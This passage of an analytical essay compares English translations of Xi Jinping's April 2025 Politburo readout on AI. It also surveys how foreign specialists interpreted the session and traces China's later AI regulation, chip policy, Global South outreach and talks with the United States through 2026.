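| 新型举国体制 | new structure for leveraging national capabilities | new national system | new type of nationwide system | new system for mobilizing the resources nationwide |
| 自主可控 | autonomously controllable | autonomous, controllable | independent, controllable | autonomous, controllable |

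CSET's phrase "win superiority" makes Xi sound more ambitious than he does in Chinese. 优势 is the everyday word for an advantage, which can be narrow or temporary and leave rivals strong. It can also mean superiority, especially in military writing, but CSET translates it as "advantages" in the readout's first paragraph, about the whole-nation system. CSET also calls China's industrial system "matchless", where the Chinese word (完备) means "complete". Readers who know only this translation will therefore think Xi slightly more boastful than he was.

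Xi's sentence about AI as a public good uses the word "international" (国际), which Xinhua translates as "global". ChinaTalk calls this a mistranslation. It argues that "global" (全球) would treat the world as one, whereas something "international" passes between nations, which need not all get the same terms. On a reading it admits is cynical, Xi was offering good deals to countries that work with China. Xinhua's English is indeed inexact, and Xi's speechwriters clearly could have used 全球, since they used it three times in the same paragraph. But 国际公共产品 ("international public good") is a stock phrase in Chinese diplomacy, and Xinhua used it in July 2026 for China's contributions to innovation and global governance in general. The wording is therefore poor evidence of a plan for a sphere of influence, and the promise of help to the Global South is a better place to look for Xi's intentions. ChinaTalk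 is more convincing when it observes that the public good in Xi's sentence is AI itself, not AI safety.

The two words translated as "unprecedented" are a deliberate pair. The opportunities are 前所未有, literally "never existed before", and the risks are 前所未遇, "never encountered before". Using "unprecedented" for both is defensible, since the meanings overlap and English has no neat equivalent of the pair. However, "unprecedented risk" tends to suggest an unusually large risk in English, while the Chinese word describes an unfamiliar one. Xinhua's "not seen before" is safer. Xi was saying that AI poses new kinds of problem, and he did not say how bad they might be.

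The finance phrase, to "do a good article" (做好文章) on something, is an idiom for working hard at it and making the most of it. Since October 2023 the Party has listed technology finance among five such "articles" for the financial system. CSET translates the idiom literally, which makes a call for more and better funding read as an order to write documents. CSIS makes a different mistake in the paragraph on innovation, which calls for companies to lead (企业主导). It translates a list of partners (companies, universities, research institutes and users) as a list of qualities, describing the system as "industry-led, research-oriented, application-oriented".

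新型举国体制 has no good short translation. "New national system" is too vague to help a newcomer, while CSET's long phrase at least explains the purpose. Translating 自主可控 as "autonomously controllable" is unfortunate in a text about AI, because it suggests machines that act on their own or control themselves. DigiChina's editor, Graham Webster, prefers "independent" or "indigenous" and says the clear meaning is freedom from troublesome foreign dependence or interference. The word for "controllable" (可控) reappears in the paragraph on risk, where Xi wants people to control what AI does. In 自主可控, he wants China to control its supply of technology.

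The Chinese formula 安全、可靠、可控 is the same in 2018 and 2025, but the English translations of 安全 differ. DigiChina chose "secure" for the 2018 speech, whereas all four English versions of the 2025 readout use "safe" or "safety". Readers who compare only the English could wrongly conclude that Xi had moved from national security to AI safety. Webster acknowledges that the right English word varies with the context and is rarely perfect.

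### Whether the full speech is in print

All of these versions translate a summary, not the speech itself. Xi's address to the October 2024 session on culture was published in full less than six months later in Qiushi, the Party's main theoretical journal. He opened by saying the session was meant to review what China had achieved in culture, analyse the new situation and think about how to move faster. If the AI speech has a similar opening, its full text might explain why the Politburo chose the subject in April 2025.

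Qiushi does not appear to have printed the AI speech. On 3 December 2026 Xinhua announced a new volume of Party documents covering March 2024 to October 2025. Of its 86 items, 41 are by Xi and 16 had never been public. Xinhua's list of the main items includes his speeches to the study sessions on employment, Party discipline and culture, though the volume prints only the "main part" of the employment speech. The volume covers the right months and could include the AI speech, but there is no confirmation that it does. Official writers were still relying on the readout in the summer of 2026, when every phrase Xinhua quoted from the session already appeared in it.

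## How the 2025 session was read abroad and what China did next

Within about a week of the April 2025 session, foreign specialists had interpreted the same eight paragraphs in conflicting ways. They disagreed about whether Xi had become more worried about AI's risks, whether he wanted to beat the United States to the most powerful systems or to spread existing ones through the economy, and why he was offering help to poorer countries.

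China's laws and plans since the April 2025 session are a better guide to its AI policy than the session's readout, although several were already under way at the time and others only repeat Xi's phrases.

### How worried the leadership was

Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace made the strongest claim, writing in DigiChina that "unprecedented risks and challenges" was Xi's most direct acknowledgement of AI safety concerns to date. He took the call for monitoring, warning and emergency systems as a sign of "imminent regulatory action". Wagner and Zhou of Concordia AI agreed that the wording and the detail were new, but thought Xi was giving existing priorities more prominence. They doubted that Xi would speed anything up, since the standards bodies already had detailed work plans. Concordia AI was a little bolder in its newsletter, AI Safety in China, suggesting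 that new standards or regulations might now come faster.

Helen Toner thought the readout was most notable for how closely it followed earlier Party messages, despite the changes in the technology. She allowed that the leaders might be avoiding newer subjects only in public, and pointed to a flurry of Chinese standards and rules for generative AI. The anonymous ChinaTalk writer found the new language on risk striking, but wrote that "actions, not words" would show whether the leaders were serious.

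Chinese companies and officials had addressed AI safety before the April session. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) records that 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, endorsed voluntary safety commitments in December 2024. In January 2025 Ding Xuexiang, the Politburo Standing Committee member in charge of science and technology, told the World Economic Forum in Davos that a driver can't accelerate with confidence if the brakes don't work. The revised national emergency plan of 25 February listed AI safety among the risks to monitor, alongside animal epidemics and financial anomalies. Three days later the Politburo held a study session on public safety, where Xi grouped AI risks with disasters, unsafe food and cyberattacks and called for prevention. Xi had therefore raised AI risks with the Politburo two months before Zheng Nanning's lecture, and this favours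 Wagner and Zhou's reading over Singer's.

Singer also thought that Xi had taken the idea of AI as a "global public good" directly from scientists who worry about AI safety. Chinese and Western researchers had used the term in a statement they issued at a September 2024 meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Venice. ChinaTalk suggests that the idea may have reached Xi through Xue Lan, a Tsinghua University professor who has lectured the Politburo three times. Xue took part in the Venice meeting and was the lead author of a report that used the term.

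This is possible, but Singer's phrase "directly borrowed" is too strong. In Chinese, Xi said "international", not "global". He was also speaking of AI itself, whereas the scientists argued that every country gains when anyone makes AI safer, so a government could agree with Xi without spending anything on safety.

Singer also thought Xi's speech made the China AI Safety and Development Association more credible and showed that its influence was growing. Eight universities, laboratories and think tanks had launched the association during the Paris AI summit in February 2025, presenting it as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. ChinaTalk noticed that the association's papers in Paris had proposed "early warning thresholds" for AI that might pose catastrophic risks, which resembles Xi's call for early warning.

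A simpler source for Xi's words is China's Emergency Response Law, which since 2007 has had a chapter on monitoring and early warning followed by one on emergency response. Speechwriters who wanted to treat AI as another public hazard would have found the whole sequence there.

The association looked weak in early 2025. Concordia AI noted that no official had publicly confirmed the government backing the association claimed, and that its domestic mandate and its ability to test models were unclear. ChinaTalk dismissed it as mostly a "talk shop" for dealing with foreigners. Singer partly came to share this view. With Karson Elmgren and Oliver Guest, he concluded in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (2025) that the association's main function so far was to represent China in international discussions.

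### What regulators did about risk

Most of the regulation that followed the session had started earlier. Four agencies issued China's rules on labelling AI-generated content in March 2025, six weeks before Xi spoke, and companies had to comply from 1 September. The rules require visible labels on synthetic text, images, audio and video, and hidden labels in the files' metadata.

On 15 September 2025 the cybersecurity authorities released version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework. It says more than the first version about systems that escape human control and about people using AI to make weapons. The framework continued earlier work by the standards committee TC260, which in January 2025 had proposed standards on loss of control and on keeping models' behaviour in line with human intentions, according to Concordia AI. The framework is guidance, so companies aren't legally required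 to follow it.

If the session influenced any law, it was most likely the amended Cybersecurity Law, which the legislature passed on 28 October 2025 and which took effect on 1 January 2026. One new article commits the state to supporting AI research and computing infrastructure, improving ethical norms and strengthening "risk monitoring and assessment". Regulators had been revising the law since 2022, but legislators added the AI article only after Xi's speech, and it covers similar subjects. The article gives developers no specific duties. The draft rules for human-like chatbots that the internet regulator published in December 2025 are much more demanding, and would require companies to watch for emotional dependence and step in when a user threatens suicide. Like the earlier rules on deepfakes, they respond to a particular kind of product.

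Singer's prediction was least accurate about a general AI law. The State Council had listed a draft in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024. Its 2025 plan, published less than three weeks after the session, dropped the draft and included only legislative work on AI's "healthy development". The legislature's Standing Committee had been just as cautious in March, when it promised to "strengthen legislative research".

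Scholars have drafted their own AI law without waiting for the government. AI Safety in China describes the third version of a model law by a group under Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, also from March 2025. It would require licences for high-risk uses of AI and protect whistleblowers who report serious dangers or falsified safety assessments. The model law is influential among experts but has no official status. Officials were still investigating what the law should be in November 2026, more than 18 months after Xi asked them to hurry. That month the standing committee of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, an advisory body, heard a report on its own research into "advancing the rule of law for AI", according to Xinhua.

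### A race for supremacy or a plan to spread AI

In DigiChina, Paul Triolo of the Asia Society read Xi's passage on chips and software as a direct response to American policy. He argued that China's leaders probably saw falling behind in AI as an existential threat, and that they increasingly believed Washington meant to reach artificial general intelligence first and use it against them. "For Xi and the Politburo, game on for AI supremacy," he concluded. In Sinocism, Bill Bishop called the session more bad news for the American chipmaker Nvidia and more good news for its Chinese rival Huawei. He thought the two countries had passed the "point of no return" in building separate AI systems, however far Washington relaxed its export controls.

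In Kristy Loke's view, China believes it can win the AI competition by getting AI into use, without racing to general intelligence. She links this to Xi's 2020 slogan, the "Four Orientations", which she says puts economic transformation and value creation at the centre of science policy. This emphasis would also explain why, after ChatGPT's release, the government worked on markets and on wider access to data and computing power instead of putting its key resources behind a few chosen companies.

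Much of this disagreement arises because the commentators focused on different paragraphs. Triolo and Bishop concentrated on chips, and Loke on applications. A government that wants AI in every factory also needs a supply of chips that nobody can cut off, so Xi could easily have meant both. "Supremacy" is Triolo's word, and he describes the race to general intelligence as something Chinese leaders attribute to the United States.

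It is harder to say whether China's leaders want general intelligence themselves. Johanna Costigan of the Paulson Institute expected them to support it as long as it had economic uses and basic safety mechanisms. ChinaTalk called the session "a continuation of ambiguity". In its view, the emphasis on applications ruled out any single technological goal, but national planning of computing power is also what a push for general intelligence would need.

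People can therefore use the session to argue for opposite American policies. Bishop's reading helps those who want the United States to press ahead, since it implies that American restraint would not slow China's drive for independence. In *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S.* (2025), Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, cited Xi's warning of "unprecedented" risks against Americans who say that China doesn't care about safety and that they need not either. His argument counters that claim but does not show that China would slow down, because Xi asked for faster development in the same speech.

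The policies that followed mostly support Loke. In August 2025 the State Council published its main document on AI Plus, the policy of spreading AI through industry, public services and daily life. It sets targets for AI agents and smart devices of more than 70 per cent penetration by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030, but no target for general intelligence. The premier had already announced AI Plus in March 2024, and the document does not cite the session. But one sentence repeats Xi's "technical monitoring, risk warning, and emergency response" almost word for word, and it is the clearest trace of his remarks on risk.

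In October 2025, the Central Committee adopted proposals for the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026 to 2030) that borrow even more from the session. They repeat Xi's phrase about AI changing how scientists do research and his list of laws, policies, rules for applications and ethical principles. The Committee also tells officials to seize the "commanding heights" of AI's industrial applications, which frames AI as a race for the prize Loke described.

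On chips, Bishop was largely right. The same proposals call for "extraordinary measures" to achieve decisive breakthroughs in fields including integrated circuits and foundational software. Washington let Nvidia resume sales of its H20 chip in July 2025, and within weeks China's internet regulator summoned the company over alleged security flaws. The Financial Times reported in September that the regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip made for China, and Reuters reported in November that new state-funded data centres had to use domestic chips. But in January 2026, according to Reuters, Beijing approved a first batch of imports of the more powerful H200. Chinese companies evidently still needed foreign hardware, so "point of no return" is a fair description of the policy but a premature description of the industry.

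### The offer to other countries

Loke took Xi's promise to the Global South as a sign of growing commitment to sharing technology and knowledge about governance. Others thought it was more calculated. Toner expected the theme to run through Chinese policy while the United States retreated from international leadership. Bishop thought the paragraph read like a smart answer to the AI Diffusion rule. ChinaTalk interpreted Xi as wanting common global rules mainly so that Chinese AI could spread easily and without a backlash. It cited DeepSeek's R1, which developers in Indonesia can download and build on, as the kind of benefit Xi may have had in mind.

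The timing is evidence against Bishop's explanation, at least of the policy's origin. The United Nations General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on helping developing countries build AI capacity in July 2024, six months before the Biden administration issued the Diffusion rule. The American rule made China's existing offer more attractive.

Premier Li Qiang took the offer further at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, where he proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably with its headquarters in the same city. China also released a Global AI Governance Action Plan at the conference. The action plan opens with Xi's phrase from April, that AI can be an "international public good", and AI Plus repeated it a month later, but neither document cites the session. Three days before Li spoke, the White House had published a plan to export complete packages of American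 AI to allies, so governments could compare the two offers at almost the same time. Xi promoted the new organisation himself at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders that November. In July 2026 he addressed the World AI Conference, to which he had sent only a letter in 2018.

Public spirit and competition are hard to separate in China's actions, because other countries can gain from cheap Chinese models while China gains customers and votes on technical standards. The free models are the best evidence of public spirit, since nobody can take back a file that users have already downloaded. The proposed organisation is harder to judge. A headquarters in Shanghai would give China influence, but a better test of China's motives is whether members could adopt the organisation's standards and still buy their AI outside China.

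China held separate talks with the United States. After a summit in September 2026, the US government announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The US Treasury secretary said that humans would always take part in military decisions made with AI, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), but no written statement from the talks included that promise.

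The Chinese wording on human control dates back to the Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 and does not appear in the 2025 readout. Singer had hoped that shared concepts might open "narrow but viable pathways" to common rules. The dialogue is such a pathway, but it resulted more from the two presidents' meetings than from anything Xi told the Politburo.

### Later study sessions

The Politburo has returned to subjects close to AI since April 2025. On 28 November 2025 it studied how to govern online content. CSET's note to its translation, *At the 23rd Collective Study Session of the Chinese Communist Party Central Committee Politburo*, concludes that Xi still worried about keeping control of online discussion but appeared to see AI more as a help than as a threat. His vague warning in April about AI's risks could have covered political content, but he also seems to have expected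 AI to help censors.

The session on future industries on 30 January 2026 is closer to the 2025 speech. The lecturer was Yu Xiaohui of CAICT, the state think tank that helped found the AI safety association. In CSIS's translation, Xi again wanted to rely on the new whole-nation system and have companies lead. He also asked officials for "scientific and effective" ways to regulate new industries without stifling them. The readout does not mention AI, although the Five-Year Plan proposals list robots and other machines with "embodied" AI among the future industries.

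On 30 July 2026, before the autumn talks with Trump, the Politburo studied how to modernise the armed forces. According to Xinhua, Xi called for more military use of "unmanned intelligent technology" and for gradually building an "intelligentised" military system. This is better evidence of military competition in AI than anything in the April 2025 readout, which does not mention the armed forces.

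Neither the People's Daily Online table nor CSIS's list shows another session on AI itself. In late November, the defence session was still the newest on CSIS's list. The unreported 26th session could have been about AI, but there is no evidence that it was.
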